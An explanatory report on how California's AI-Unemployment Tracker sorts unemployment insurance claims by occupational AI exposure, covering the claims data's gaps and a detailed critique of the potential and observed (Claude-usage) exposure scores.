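# How California's AI-Unemployment Tracker measures AI-related job displacement

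## What the tracker is and the question it tries to answer

The California AI-Unemployment Tracker is a public dashboard that sorts the state's unemployment insurance claims by how exposed each claimant's last occupation was to artificial intelligence. An occupation is exposed if AI could do, or already does, a good part of its tasks. The California Policy Lab, a nonpartisan research institute at the University of California, built the tracker with the Employment Development Department (EDD), the state agency that runs unemployment insurance. It went live on 25 June 2026. The first monthly update, on 24 July, added the June figures, and the most recent, on 12 November, added the October figures.

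Reports of layoffs blamed on AI have multiplied since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Ben Hyman, a senior researcher at the lab, described "considerable speculation" and "very little evidence" in an interview for Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026). In the lab's first results, published on launch day as *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide surge in claims from occupations highly exposed to AI through May 2026. Claims had risen among college graduates in those occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in parts of the technology industry. Hyman told Route Fifty that the results should be treated as "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response."

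### Who runs it and what the governor ordered

The California Policy Lab calculates the tracker's figures from tabulations of claims records held by the California Employment Development Department (EDD), under an agreement on privacy and permitted uses. On the page where it hosts the dashboard, *AI and the Labor Market*, the EDD states that the lab alone did the calculations and is responsible for any errors. Hyman and Till von Wachter, an economics professor at UCLA and faculty director of the lab's site there, are the study's first two authors and take questions about the method. The Russell Sage Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for part of the work. Hyman and von Wachter also head a wider project at the lab, *AI and the Future of Work*, on whether unemployment benefits and retraining are enough to help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

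On 21 May 2026, five weeks before the tracker's launch, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on AI and the workforce. Item 7 of the State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) gave the EDD 90 days, until 19 August, to launch "a dashboard showing AI's impacts on employment across various sectors" from unemployment insurance data. The tracker appeared 55 days before the deadline. The lab had probably started work well before the order, since five weeks is a short time to build a tracker and the lab's Sloan grant number includes the year 2025. The order also allowed the EDD to consult leading AI labs that had published related data, and both of the tracker's exposure measures draw on AI labs' published work. One comes from a team of OpenAI and academic researchers, and the other from Anthropic's data on how people use its chatbot, Claude.

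The dashboard was one of several ways Newsom wanted the state to watch the labor market, according to *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (California Governor's Office, 2026). State officials also had 180 days to recommend changes to the law requiring larger employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff (a WARN notice). Twice a year through 2027, the EDD must summarize what businesses report about technology's role in their hiring and workforce decisions. Those sources could show what unemployment claims can't, such as a layoff before it happens or a vacancy that a company decides never to fill.

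Newsom's order called for a display of AI's *impacts*, but the tracker does not show those. The California Governor's Office, in *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026), announced a way to "monitor and detect AI-related job loss" and wrote that the data "does demonstrate impacts to workers in high-exposure AI positions." The same day, the California Policy Lab warned in *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) that the tracker cannot determine whether AI directly caused specific layoffs. The lab's version is right, although the title of its own study includes "AI-related job loss," which the data cannot isolate.

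### What a user sees

The charts show how many initial claims Californians filed each month, and what share of them came from occupations with high, moderate or low exposure. One version of the charts uses *potential exposure*, a score for whether a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) could at least halve the time a task takes. The other uses *observed exposure*, a score for how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks. Other charts show the average exposure score of everyone who filed.

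Users can break the figures down by age, education, gender, industry, race and ethnicity, and region. The California Policy Lab defines each of these on its page *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). Region means where the claimant lives, so someone who lives in Stockton and lost an office job in San Jose counts toward the San Joaquin Valley, not the Bay Area. Industry means the industry of the last employer, so an accountant at a hospital counts under health care. The lab leaves claimants aged 25 and under and those aged 66 and over off the age chart because their numbers are small and fluctuate, but includes them in the spreadsheet that accompanies the dashboard.

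The California Employment Development Department wrote in *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026), a blog post from the day of the first monthly update, that the figures would help it see where people most need job-search help, retraining or guidance on health coverage. For that purpose, the cause of a layoff may not matter much, though it matters much more to anyone who wants to know whether AI is destroying jobs. A region with a sudden rise in unemployed bookkeepers needs help for them whatever put them out of work.

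### Unemployment insurance and the initial claim

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's pay for a limited time after a layoff. In California, people who earned enough beforehand and lost their job through no fault of their own can collect up to half of their former weekly earnings for up to 26 weeks, with a maximum of $450 a week. Because of this cap, a worker who made $1,800 a week, or about $94,000 a year, gets at most a quarter of their former pay.

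An *initial claim* is the application that starts or restarts these payments, and it can be new or additional. A new claim is a worker's first in a benefit year, which lasts 12 months, according to *Initial Claims* (2025), a dataset note from the California Employment Development Department. An additional claim comes from someone who went back to work, skipped at least one week of certifying for benefits, and then reopened the old claim before the benefit year ended. A stagehand who loses one job in February and the next in September can file two initial claims within the year. The tracker counts both, so its totals differ slightly from the number of people who file. The totals also leave out people who lose a job and never file, including gig workers.

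Claimants pick their former occupation from a standard list when they apply. The tracker relies on that one answer to match each claim to an AI exposure score.

### Exposure, adoption and cause

AI caused a job loss if the loss would not have happened without AI. Checking this directly would require observing the same employer in the same month in a world without AI. No claim form or payroll record can contain that information, however carefully someone fills it out.

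Dana, an invented worker, answered billing calls for an internet provider in Fresno until she lost the job in March 2026. We can ask three separate questions about her.

*Exposure* describes Dana's occupation. Customer service representatives are one of the lab's standard examples of a highly exposed group, so her claim counts as high-exposure once she picks that occupation from the list, even if her employer never used AI.

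*Adoption* is whether her employer had actually put AI to work on billing calls. *Cause* is whether Dana would still have the job if AI did not exist. Exposure doesn't establish either one, and adoption doesn't establish cause, as a few versions of her story show.

| What happened at the internet provider | Did it adopt AI? | Did AI cause Dana's job loss? |
|---|---|---|
| It lost a large contract and cut staff everywhere | No | No |
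| It installed a chatbot for billing questions, then merged with a competitor and closed the duplicate call center | Yes | No |
| It installed a chatbot that took over most billing calls, and cut the team that used to answer them | Yes | Yes |
| A competitor ran its support on AI, undercut the provider's prices and took its customers | No | Yes |

In each version, Dana files the same claim and the high-exposure count goes up by one. The price war is the easiest version to overlook because her employer never bought any AI. A survey of her employer's own AI use would miss it too.

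AI also causes some job losses outside the high-exposure group. If the chatbot replaces the call center's workers and the provider then cancels its cleaning contract, the cleaner has lost a job because of AI, but that claim will very likely fall in the low-exposure group. Timing complicates the question too. Suppose the provider was going to move its billing calls overseas in 2027 anyway. The chatbot then brought Dana's layoff forward by a year, and whether she "lost her job to AI" depends on how far ahead one looks.

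The California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* states that the tracker cannot show whether AI caused a specific layoff, and that no existing dataset can definitively do so for any particular job loss. The second claim is broad but seems correct. An employer's own explanation probably comes closest, but it is one party's account of its motives, given to staff and investors who will judge the company by it.

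Even if AI can do certain work, people haven't necessarily lost that work to it, though it's easy to assume they have. The California Policy Lab points out that companies can adopt AI without laying anyone off, and may hire people to work with it. Jeffrey Wenger, a senior economist at the research organization RAND, told Route Fifty that people watch AI take over a task like data entry "and then we immediately interpret that as resulting in reduced employment."

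Semafor's *Gavin Newsom treads the line* (2026) called the measurement of AI-related job cuts "difficult — and contradictory." It contrasted a rise in California unemployment claims among workers in jobs highly exposed to AI with research by Ramp, a financial technology company, and Revelio, which tracks workforces, who found that companies heavily adopting AI had increased their hiring. These findings may not contradict each other, because Ramp and Revelio compared companies by how much they spend on AI, while the tracker compares claims by occupation. A fast-growing company can buy a lot of AI and hire many people while its slower competitors lay off customer service agents. Growth may also explain both the hiring and the AI spending, in which case we can learn little from the Ramp result about what AI does to jobs.

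Claims data can show a pattern across groups. If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, claims from highly exposed occupations should rise relative to claims from occupations that AI can barely affect, such as truck driving. A recession that hit everyone about equally would raise both and leave the comparison much the same. A widening gap would therefore be a reason to think that something was affecting exposed occupations in particular, though it could not settle Dana's case or anyone else's. The cause might not be AI, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The absence of a gap would be evidence against very large losses, but smaller ones could be hard to distinguish from normal monthly variation, and people who found new work quickly would never appear in the claims.

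Hyman and colleagues describe the method in their report and its technical appendix. It starts with scores for how exposed individual tasks are to AI, which are combined into one score for each occupation. The lab translates these scores into the coarser occupation codes in the claims records, attaches a score to every claim it can, and sorts the claims into the three exposure groups. It then counts the claims in each group every month and compares how the groups have changed since November 2022, both statewide and among particular kinds of workers. As a test, the lab also looked at six employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI, to see whether claims from highly exposed occupations jumped when those layoffs took place.

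## Which job losses unemployment claims count and which they miss

The California Policy Lab uses unemployment claims because they arrive quickly and describe the workers who lost their jobs. The lab published the October 2026 figures 12 days after the month ended, and government agencies and forecasters already watch claims for early signs of a weakening labor market. The records also cover everyone who applies. The Current Population Survey, the federal survey behind the national unemployment rate, reaches about 60,000 households a month nationwide, so it includes few newly laid-off Californians in any one month.

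Claims also separate layoffs from slower hiring. A company's headcount falls when it lays people off or doesn't replace people who quit, and headcount data don't distinguish between the two. Hiring can also hide layoffs in headcount data. If a software company lays off 100 programmers and hires 100 salespeople, its headcount stays the same, but the programmers can still file claims. Hyman and colleagues add that earlier studies of AI and headcounts either had no direct measure of education or could not follow workers into unemployment. Claims records include each applicant's education, region and industry.

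Hyman and colleagues report that 30.3 percent of initial claims from 2023 to 2025 came from high-exposure occupations. They cite this figure in reply to the objection that workers in AI-exposed occupations are well educated, find new jobs easily and rarely file for unemployment benefits. The figure shows that many of these workers file, but not what fraction of those laid off do. If high-exposure occupations accounted for 40 percent of layoffs in those years, for example, their workers would have filed much less often than others.

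### What each record contains

The tracker counts additional claims as well as new ones, so someone who returns to work and then loses a job again can be counted more than once. *Increasing Equity and Improving Measurement in the U.S. Unemployment System* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2022) counted 2.7 million initial claims for regular benefits in California between March and October 2021, but only 1.9 million people entering the system. Treating each claim as a separate person would have overstated the number of people by 42 percent. The gap is probably smaller outside the pandemic. *Disparities in Access to Unemployment Insurance During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2023) left out additional claims because they represent only re-entries.

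Additional claims may have distorted the tracker's Bay Area comparison for most of 2022. High-exposure claims were unusually low relative to low-exposure claims, and Hyman and colleagues think this was probably because the low-exposure group included many additional claims. The lab's monthly updates call the totals "new initial claims," but its definition includes both new and additional claims.

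The tracker dates claims by when workers apply, not when they were laid off, so people who wait a month to apply appear in the data a month late. According to the California Employment Development Department, a claim begins on the Sunday of the week in which the worker applies. The tracker assigns the claim to the month in which that week ends. Someone who applied on Monday 29 June 2026 therefore counts toward July, because the week ended on Saturday 4 July.

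Counting claims in whole weeks gives some months more weeks than others. September 2026 had four Saturdays and October had five, so at a steady weekly pace October would show 25 percent more claims than September. The lab's three-month averages remove most of this difference, but July to September still had 13 Saturdays and August to October had 14.

Nobody verifies the occupation that a claimant picks. Dana, the billing agent from Fresno, could reasonably pick a customer service title or a clerical one. The tracker uses coarse occupation codes, which blur some of these distinctions. If mistakes are about equally common in both directions, they put some exposed workers in the low-exposure group and some unexposed workers in the high-exposure group, which makes a real difference between the groups look smaller than it is. The lab leaves out the small minority of claims with no occupation code.

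Claimants report their date of birth, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. The form offers two options for gender and five for race and ethnicity. Education is missing from 3 to 4 percent of new claims, depending on the exposure group.

The tracker assigns each claim to the region where the claimant lives, using the 14 regions through which California plans its workforce services. In the June report, "San Francisco Bay Area" means only the region made up of San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara and San Benito counties. Oakland and Berkeley are in a separate East Bay region. A programmer who lives in Oakland and loses a job in San Francisco therefore counts toward "the rest of California" when the lab compares it with the Bay Area. This probably makes the Bay Area's rise in high-exposure claims look less distinctive than it would if the lab could map claims by workplace.

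The industry field relies on information from the employer and is sometimes unknown. It also arrives late. According to a note under the June report's industry charts, the industry data end in the second quarter of 2025, almost a year before the report's other figures. Yet Hyman and colleagues describe claims in technology sectors as elevated "well into 2025 and May 2026." If the note is right, the industry data cannot support the claim about May 2026.

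### Who qualifies, and for how much

Besides having lost a job through no fault of their own, claimants must be able to work, available for work and looking for it. They must also have earned enough during a one-year "base period." According to the California Employment Development Department's *How Unemployment Insurance Benefits Are Computed*, that means at least $1,300 in the highest-earning quarter, or at least $900 in that quarter and total base-period earnings of at least 1.25 times that quarter's. The base period is normally the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. If a worker didn't earn enough in those, the department checks the last four completed quarters instead.

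California's $1,300 earnings requirement is low. At $16.90 an hour, a Los Angeles County minimum wage cited in NELP's *Revitalizing Unemployment Insurance in California* (2024), a worker earns that much in about 77 hours. Washington State requires 680 hours of work (McQuillan and Moore, *Barriers to Benefits*, 2026). A graduate who started a full-time job in California in January 2026 and lost it in April would qualify. The lab lists a short work history among the reasons young workers are missing from claims, but the earnings rule should exclude few people who have held a full-time job for several months.

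An initial claim is an application, so the count also includes people who turn out not to qualify. In December 2019, 78 percent of new claimants in California eventually received a payment, according to the 2023 study by Bell and colleagues. The others either found work quickly or did not qualify, for instance because they had quit. Claims from workers who quit slightly inflate the tracker's count of job losses.

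California caps unemployment benefits at $450 a week, about 16 percent of a $150,000 salary, so well-paid workers have little reason to apply. NELP, a workers' advocacy group, notes that the state has not raised its benefits in nearly two decades and that the average payment in 2023 was $368.53 a week. In a paper on Washington State, McQuillan and Moore (2025) concluded that more generous benefits lead more people to claim. As salaries rise and California's cap stays the same, filing may slowly decline among highly paid workers, many of whom work in occupations highly exposed to AI.

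### The people who never file

Only about half of eligible jobless workers in the United States claim benefits, according to the research that McQuillan and Moore review. The lab estimates that roughly 58 percent of affected employees claimed benefits after six layoffs that employers attributed to AI.

Each missing group lowers the tracker's count of AI-related job losses. The effect on the *share* of claims from high-exposure occupations varies by group, because leaving out some groups also removes many claims from low-exposure occupations. The directions of these effects given below are judgments, since nobody has measured them for the tracker.

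| Who is missing | AI-related losses that leave no claim | Likely effect on the high-exposure share |
|---|---|---|
| People who find work quickly | Layoffs of workers whose skills are in demand | Lowers it if exposed workers find jobs faster |
| People who don't know of the benefit | Layoffs of first-time job losers and others new to the system | Unclear |
| People who leave the labor force | Layoffs that end in early retirement or a return to school | Unclear |
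| Self-employed and gig workers | Freelance translators and proofreaders losing clients | Unclear, since drivers and couriers are missing too |
| People ineligible because of legal status | Relatively few, if most work in farming, construction and similar jobs | Raises it |
| People too new to work to qualify | Layoffs within weeks of starting a first job | Probably small |

Surveys give some idea of how large these groups are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023) reports on a national survey of unemployed people who had worked in the past year. Among those who hadn't applied for benefits, 55 percent believed they were ineligible and 17 percent expected to start work soon. *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (Cramer and Nunn, 2026) uses the 2018 and 2022 rounds of the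 same survey and excludes people who thought they were ineligible. Of the remaining non-applicants, 25 percent expected to be back at work soon, 20 percent disliked the program or felt they didn't need it, and 9 percent did not know about it or how to file. Not knowing about the benefit therefore seems to be a fairly small part of the problem. Mistaken beliefs about eligibility could be a larger part, but the survey cannot show which beliefs were mistaken.

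Laid-off workers who don't file for unemployment affect the trend less than the total, as long as the filing rate stays the same. Suppose layoffs in exposed occupations rise from 10,000 to 12,000 a month and half of those workers file. Claims rise from 5,000 to 6,000, and the tracker shows the correct 20 percent increase. If the filing rate instead drops to 45 percent because new jobs are easy to find, claims reach only 5,400 and the tracker shows an 8 percent increase. If it rises to 55 percent because jobs are hard to find, claims reach 6,600 and the tracker shows a 32 percent increase.

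Bureau of Labor Statistics figures suggest that the third case is realistic. Only 19 percent of people unemployed for less than five weeks had applied for benefits, compared with 37 percent of those unemployed for 15 to 26 weeks. If AI makes it harder to find another job in the same occupation, claims could rise even without more layoffs. That rise would still be a sign of trouble for exposed workers.

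Unemployment claims miss jobs that employers never fill, which may be the largest gap. Dana's employer could have installed its chatbot, stopped hiring and let the billing team shrink as people quit. People who quit generally cannot collect benefits, and the applicants the company would have hired would not have lost a job there. The tracker could show no change even if the whole team disappeared this way.

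The gap matters most for people starting their careers. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among younger workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, but payroll studies have found falling employment among entry-level workers in exposed occupations. The lab attributes the difference to young people being less likely to file claims. Slower hiring explains it at least as well, because it can reduce entry-level employment without producing claims, even if every eligible young worker files.

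### Who claims, by age, education and pay

Age makes the clearest difference in who applies for unemployment benefits. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, about 8 percent of unemployed people aged 16 to 24 who had worked in the past year had applied, compared with 31 percent of those aged 25 to 54 and 35 percent of those 55 and over. These are national figures for 2022 and include people who quit. California's rates may differ, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be absent there.

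Application rates by education and by occupation give conflicting evidence on whether the tracker undercounts layoffs in high-exposure occupations. Among unemployed people aged 25 and over, 23 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree had applied for benefits, compared with 36 percent of those who finished their education with high school. The education figures alone would suggest an undercount, because nearly half of new claimants from high-exposure occupations have a degree. But people from management and professional jobs applied more often (25 percent) than people from service jobs (22 percent) or production and transportation jobs (19 percent). The service and transportation groups include the lab's two standard examples of low-exposure work, nursing assistants and heavy truck drivers.

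Higher-paid workers seem more likely to claim unemployment benefits, at least in Washington State. McQuillan and Moore studied 50,000 people there who had probably lost their jobs but had not applied, and sent some of them letters about the benefits. They report that high-wage workers were already more likely to claim before the experiment, so the letters brought more low-wage workers onto benefits. Some letters also stressed that workers earn their benefits through work, which raised applications by a further 0.4 percentage points, mostly among better-paid workers. In a separate survey, better-paid workers felt more stigma about claiming, despite apparently being more likely to claim.

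The evidence from California is less direct. The 2022 report by Bell and colleagues found that women and workers with a high school education or less had higher claim rates in the first year of the pandemic. Those rates are shares of the whole labor force, so they reflect both who lost jobs and who chose to file. The report also found that a larger share of unemployed people received benefits in counties with higher incomes and better broadband access, and a smaller share did in areas with more Hispanic residents or more people with limited English. Correcting the tracker would require filing rates among laid-off Californians in each occupation, which these figures do not provide. Young workers are almost certainly underrepresented, but it is unclear whether workers highly exposed to AI are underrepresented as a whole.

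### Small cells and later revisions

To protect claimants' privacy, the California Employment Development Department withholds figures for any cell with very few claims, so some rows are missing from the download. These missing rows represent small numbers of claims, not zero. Adding up the published rows for a small region such as Humboldt, a single county, may therefore give less than the true total. A group can also seem to appear suddenly when its claims rise just enough for the department to publish them. Statewide totals should hardly be affected.

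The department treats recent figures as preliminary and may revise earlier months as it processes late and amended claims. Late claims can only add to a month's count, so the newest month probably starts out slightly low. So far the revisions seem small. The California Policy Lab put July's three-month average of high-exposure claims at about 52,800 on the potential measure and reported the same number a month later. August's average of 52,200 was also unchanged in the September update. Because these averages are rounded to the nearest hundred, a single month's count could still have changed by a hundred claims or so without affecting them.

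## Scoring occupations for exposure to AI

Both of the tracker's exposure measures start from the tasks listed in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET breaks each job into short task statements, such as "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons" for the cashiers who exchange chips and money in a casino. Workers rate how important each task is to their job on a scale from 1 to 5.

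### Potential exposure

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, created the potential measure, and the journal *Science* published the final version in 2024. They covered 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Each task gets one of three labels:

- 1 if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half
- 0.5 if the model could do so only with additional software built on top of it
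- 0 otherwise

The work also has to stay equally good, meaning that the recipient would not notice or care that a language model had helped. A task can get a label of 0 even if AI is useful for it, such as when a model could save 40 percent of the time.

The researchers labeled some of the tasks themselves and gave the rest to people who had already reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They also had an early version of GPT-4 label every task. People and GPT-4 chose the same label about 66 percent of the time. According to Hyman and colleagues, each task gets the label chosen by the majority, and ChatGPT's label breaks ties.

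An occupation's score is the average of its task labels, weighted by importance:

> P = Σ (mᵢ ÷ M) × eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the label of task i, mᵢ is the task's importance rating, and M is the sum of the ratings for all the occupation's tasks. The lab describes the weights this way, but Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O\*NET classes as "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. They also tried importance ratings and found no significant change in their results, so the difference probably matters little.

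The California Policy Lab says a score of 0.5 means that AI could affect about half of a job's tasks. But a job also scores 0.5 if a language model could halve the time needed for all of its tasks, but only with extra software. On the human raters' labels, AI could affect 46 percent of the average occupation's tasks, but the average score is only 0.30 because most of those tasks need extra software and therefore count for half.

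### Observed exposure

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic matched one million Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. Their data became the first release of the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's series on how people use Claude.

A small Claude model first judged whether a conversation might involve an occupational task. If so, Claude matched it to a single task by working down a tree of 12 broad categories, 474 narrower ones and about 19,500 individual tasks, picking the best fit at each level. To protect privacy, the researchers dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. People checked 150 matches by hand and judged 86 percent of the chosen tasks acceptable.

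An occupation's score adds up its tasks' shares of these conversations:

> O = Σ (cᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

Here cᵢ is task i's share of all matched conversations, and nᵢ is the number of occupations that list the task. If two occupations share a task, each gets half of the task's conversations. The lab also makes a small adjustment for tasks missing from the data, which would otherwise leave the total slightly below 100 percent.

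Hyman and colleagues date the conversations to December 2024 and January 2025, but Handa and colleagues drew the sample used for occupations only from 16 to 23 December 2024. They used January conversations to study which skills Claude showed. The tracker's observed scores thus come from a single week just before Christmas, which the researchers acknowledge may not represent longer periods.

### Online merchants and gambling cage operators

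The lab's appendix works through both measures with invented figures for two occupations: online merchants, and the operators of casino cashier cages.

| Occupation | Task | Importance | Label | Share of Claude use | Occupations with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online merchants | Record sales | 5 | 1 | 60% | 2 |
| Online merchants | Execute sales | 4 | 1 | 30% | 2 |
| Cage operators | Record sales | 5 | 1 | 60% | 2 |
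| Cage operators | Execute sales | 5 | 0.5 | 30% | 2 |
| Cage operators | Log phone calls | 5 | 0 | 10% | 1 |

The merchants' potential exposure score is (5/9 × 1) + (4/9 × 1) = 1, and the cage operators' is (5/15 × 1) + (5/15 × 0.5) + (5/15 × 0) = 0.5. Executing a sale gets a lower label for cage operators because raters judge each task within its occupation, and cage operators have to hand over physical chips.

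For observed exposure, the merchants get half of the 60 percent and half of the 30 percent, for a score of 0.45. The cage operators get the same 0.45 plus the full 10 percent for phone calls, for a score of 0.55, which reverses the ranking.

The ranking reverses because potential exposure is an average and observed exposure is a sum. A task that AI can't help with lowers the average but can't lower the sum. The cage operators do all the merchants' tasks and also log calls, so their observed score could not be lower than the merchants', however rarely people used Claude for that extra task.

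Occupations share tasks less often than in the example. Hyman and colleagues report that 98.6 percent of tasks belong to only one occupation, so the rule for splitting conversations rarely matters, but the difference between averaging and summing affects every occupation.

### What an observed score means

Hyman and colleagues describe both scores as roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that are exposed to AI. That loosely describes potential exposure, but the tables in their appendix imply that the observed exposure score is the occupation's percentage of all Claude use. Computer programmers score 6.16 percent, which on this reading means that about 6 in every 100 matched conversations involve tasks from the programmers' list.

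The lab doesn't say this explicitly, but its figures make little sense otherwise. In the worked example, people use Claude for both of the merchants' tasks. If the score were the share of an occupation's tasks that people use Claude for, the merchants would score 1, but they score 0.45. The two occupations' scores also add up to exactly 1, as they would if each score were the occupation's share of all Claude use.

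The appendix plots observed scores on a logarithmic axis that runs up to 2. The logarithm of a fraction between 0 and 1 is never above 0, so the plotted scores must be percentages (the natural logarithm of 6.16 is about 1.8). The tracker's cut-off for high observed exposure, 0.107, must therefore mean 0.107 percent of Claude use, because even computer programmers would fall short of 10.7 percent.

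A score that looks tiny can therefore be fairly high. Anthropic's later work covers around 800 occupations. If that many occupations share 100 percent of Claude use, the average score is about 0.125 percent, and an occupation scoring slightly below that can count as highly exposed.

Scores also depend on one another. If people used Claude twice as much for programmers' tasks and the same amount as before for everything else, the score for interpreters and translators would fall from 0.62 percent to about 0.58 percent.

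The tracker's chart of average observed exposure among claimants shows the average percentage of Claude use that their occupations account for. Hyman and colleagues incorrectly describe this average as the share of occupational tasks that AI can complete. A few very high scores can change it a lot. If one claimant in 100 were a computer programmer instead of someone with a score of 0.1, the average would rise by about 0.06. The coarser occupation codes in the claims records would reduce this effect but not remove it.

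An occupation's score is the share of Claude conversations that resemble its tasks, so a high score doesn't show that people in the occupation use Claude. The California Employment Development Department nevertheless describes the measure as "how often workers use Anthropic's Claude platform to complete occupational tasks." Statistical assistants score 3.35 percent, or about one in 30 conversations, but California employed only about 300 of them in 2021. An occupation that small is very unlikely to produce so many of the conversations. Most probably come from students, analysts and others whose requests resemble a statistical assistant's tasks. Handa and colleagues warn that someone who asks Claude about nutrition may be a dietitian or may just want to eat better. They classed 23 percent of the conversations in their data as unrelated to work.

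### How closely the two measures agree

Across occupations, the correlation between the two measures is 0.55, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. One score therefore accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation rises to 0.63 when the lab replaces the observed score with the share of an occupation's tasks that show any Claude use.

The lab lists the ten occupations with the highest potential scores. Six of them show how far the measures can diverge.

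| Occupation | Potential exposure | Observed exposure (percent of all Claude use) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 97.5% | 0.04% |
| Computer programmers | 95.0% | 6.16% |
| Telephone operators | 89.5% | 0.00% |
| Data entry keyers | 89.3% | 0.02% |
| Statistical assistants | 89.1% | 3.35% |
| Interpreters and translators | 88.0% | 0.62% |

Proofreaders and programmers have almost the same potential score, but the programmers' observed score is about 150 times as high. Part of this gap may come from how conversations are matched to tasks. Many occupations have similar tasks, but each conversation counts toward only one task. If someone asks Claude to fix the grammar in a report, the request could match a proofreader's task or an editor's.

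The two columns in Hyman and colleagues' list are in different units, so the list can't show that people use AI far less than they could. Hyman and colleagues take the low observed scores as a sign of this, but the average observed score would be about 0.125 percent even if people did every task in the economy with Claude.

Their conclusion is probably right anyway, because better evidence supports it. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory at Anthropic released a newer measure that does estimate shares of tasks. They found that Claude covers 33 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while language models could in theory speed up 94 percent.

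*Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026), a short research note, compares seven widely used exposure scores with Claude use in 586 occupations. The scores rank occupations in roughly the right order but don't reflect how concentrated the use is, with the most exposed tenth of occupations accounting for about 45 percent of it. Claude use is higher than the scores would suggest in computing jobs and lower in office and administrative jobs. The lab's list fits this pattern, with programmers at one extreme and data entry keyers at the other.

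### Claude's users lean toward software

In the data that the tracker uses, 37.2 percent of conversations involved tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which make up only about 3.4 percent of US employment. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that if Claude's users come mainly from certain industries, the score "will simply reflect the company's market concentration." They therefore also report the potential measure, which covers all occupations and doesn't depend on who uses Claude.

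Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested how much the choice of users matters. They built ten versions of an exposure score that differed only in the source of the conversation shares, which they combined with the labels from Eloundou and colleagues. The sources were several releases of data on Claude's consumer app, several on its business customers, and data on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Yin and Ogut then compared each version with changes in employment after 2022, using census survey records from 2015 to 2024.

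The results varied considerably with the data and weighting used. Employment fell by 0.12 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra exposure with the earliest data from Claude's consumer app, and by 0.22 points with the latest. When Yin and Ogut switched from consumer to business data, the relationship reversed in every release that had both, and more exposure went with higher employment. They also reweighted the scores by each occupation's share of the workforce. This shrank the estimate from the Anthropic data by 93 percent and left it indistinguishable from zero. The Copilot estimate, from users who resemble the workforce more closely, shrank by 42 percent and remained statistically significant.

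These percentages don't apply to the tracker, which looks at unemployment claims and uses conversation shares without the labels. But the tracker has the same underlying problem, because its observed measure doesn't adjust for who uses Claude. When high-exposure claims rise on this measure, some of the rise may reflect layoffs in software, whatever their cause. A result is more convincing if it also appears on the potential measure. Yin and Ogut recommend that researchers who use platform data also publish a version weighted to the workforce, but the lab's appendix doesn't include one.

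### The potential labels assumed much weaker models

Raters for the potential measure had to base their scores on the language models then available through ChatGPT, which were from the GPT-3.5 generation, before GPT-4. Models can now work with images, operate other software and carry out long tasks by themselves. Many tasks that scored 0.5 because the necessary software didn't exist might score 1 today, and some that scored 0 might score 0.5 or 1.

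If every occupation's score rose by about the same amount, the tracker would hardly change, because it sorts occupations relative to one another. But its ranking can become wrong if some scores rise more than others. Suppose 40 percent of one occupation's work is labeled 1 and the rest 0, giving it a score of 0.40. In a second occupation, 70 percent of the work is labeled 0.5 and the rest 0, giving it a score of 0.35. Once developers build the missing software, the second occupation's score would rise to 0.70, but the tracker would still rank it below the first.

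Some evidence suggests that the old labels have held up. According to Anthropic, only 3 percent of Claude use across its first four index reports involved tasks with a label of 0. That share would probably be much higher if the raters had badly underestimated language models. But people may be slow to try AI on work that it has only recently become able to do, so this evidence is better at ruling out errors in the original ratings than labels that have since become outdated.

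The labels also depend on who does the rating. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. For much of the work, the raters did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. GPT-4's labels changed with the wording of the instructions. Yin and Ogut add that AI-generated ratings vary with the model used.

To address the worry about outdated scores, Hyman and colleagues repeat their main analysis with the measure that Massenkoff and McCrory released in March 2026. It works differently from the tracker's observed score. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory at least double the speed of the task and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude carries out automatically get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. An occupation's score is the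 average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

Some occupations score very differently on the two measures. Data entry keyers account for 0.02 percent of Claude use in the tracker's data, but the newer measure puts their coverage at 67 percent, among the highest of any occupation. Computer programmers rank first, at 75 percent. The lab's cut-off for high exposure on the newer measure is 0.096, which is close to the tracker's 0.107 but on a different scale. The lab's figure appears to mean that Claude covers 9.6 percent of a job, while the tracker's means that the job accounts for 0.107 percent of Claude use.

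With the newer scores, the lab again found no break in the statewide trend for any exposure group through May 2026. This is a useful check because the new scores add business use and a year of progress in AI. But the measure still relies on the 2023 labels to decide which tasks a language model could speed up, so a task that the raters marked 0 cannot count as covered, no matter how well AI now does it. The lab also says its "results remain unchanged" with the newer measure, but the appendix shows only the statewide result, not whether the rises among college graduates and in the Bay Area would look the same.

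### Capability, use and job loss

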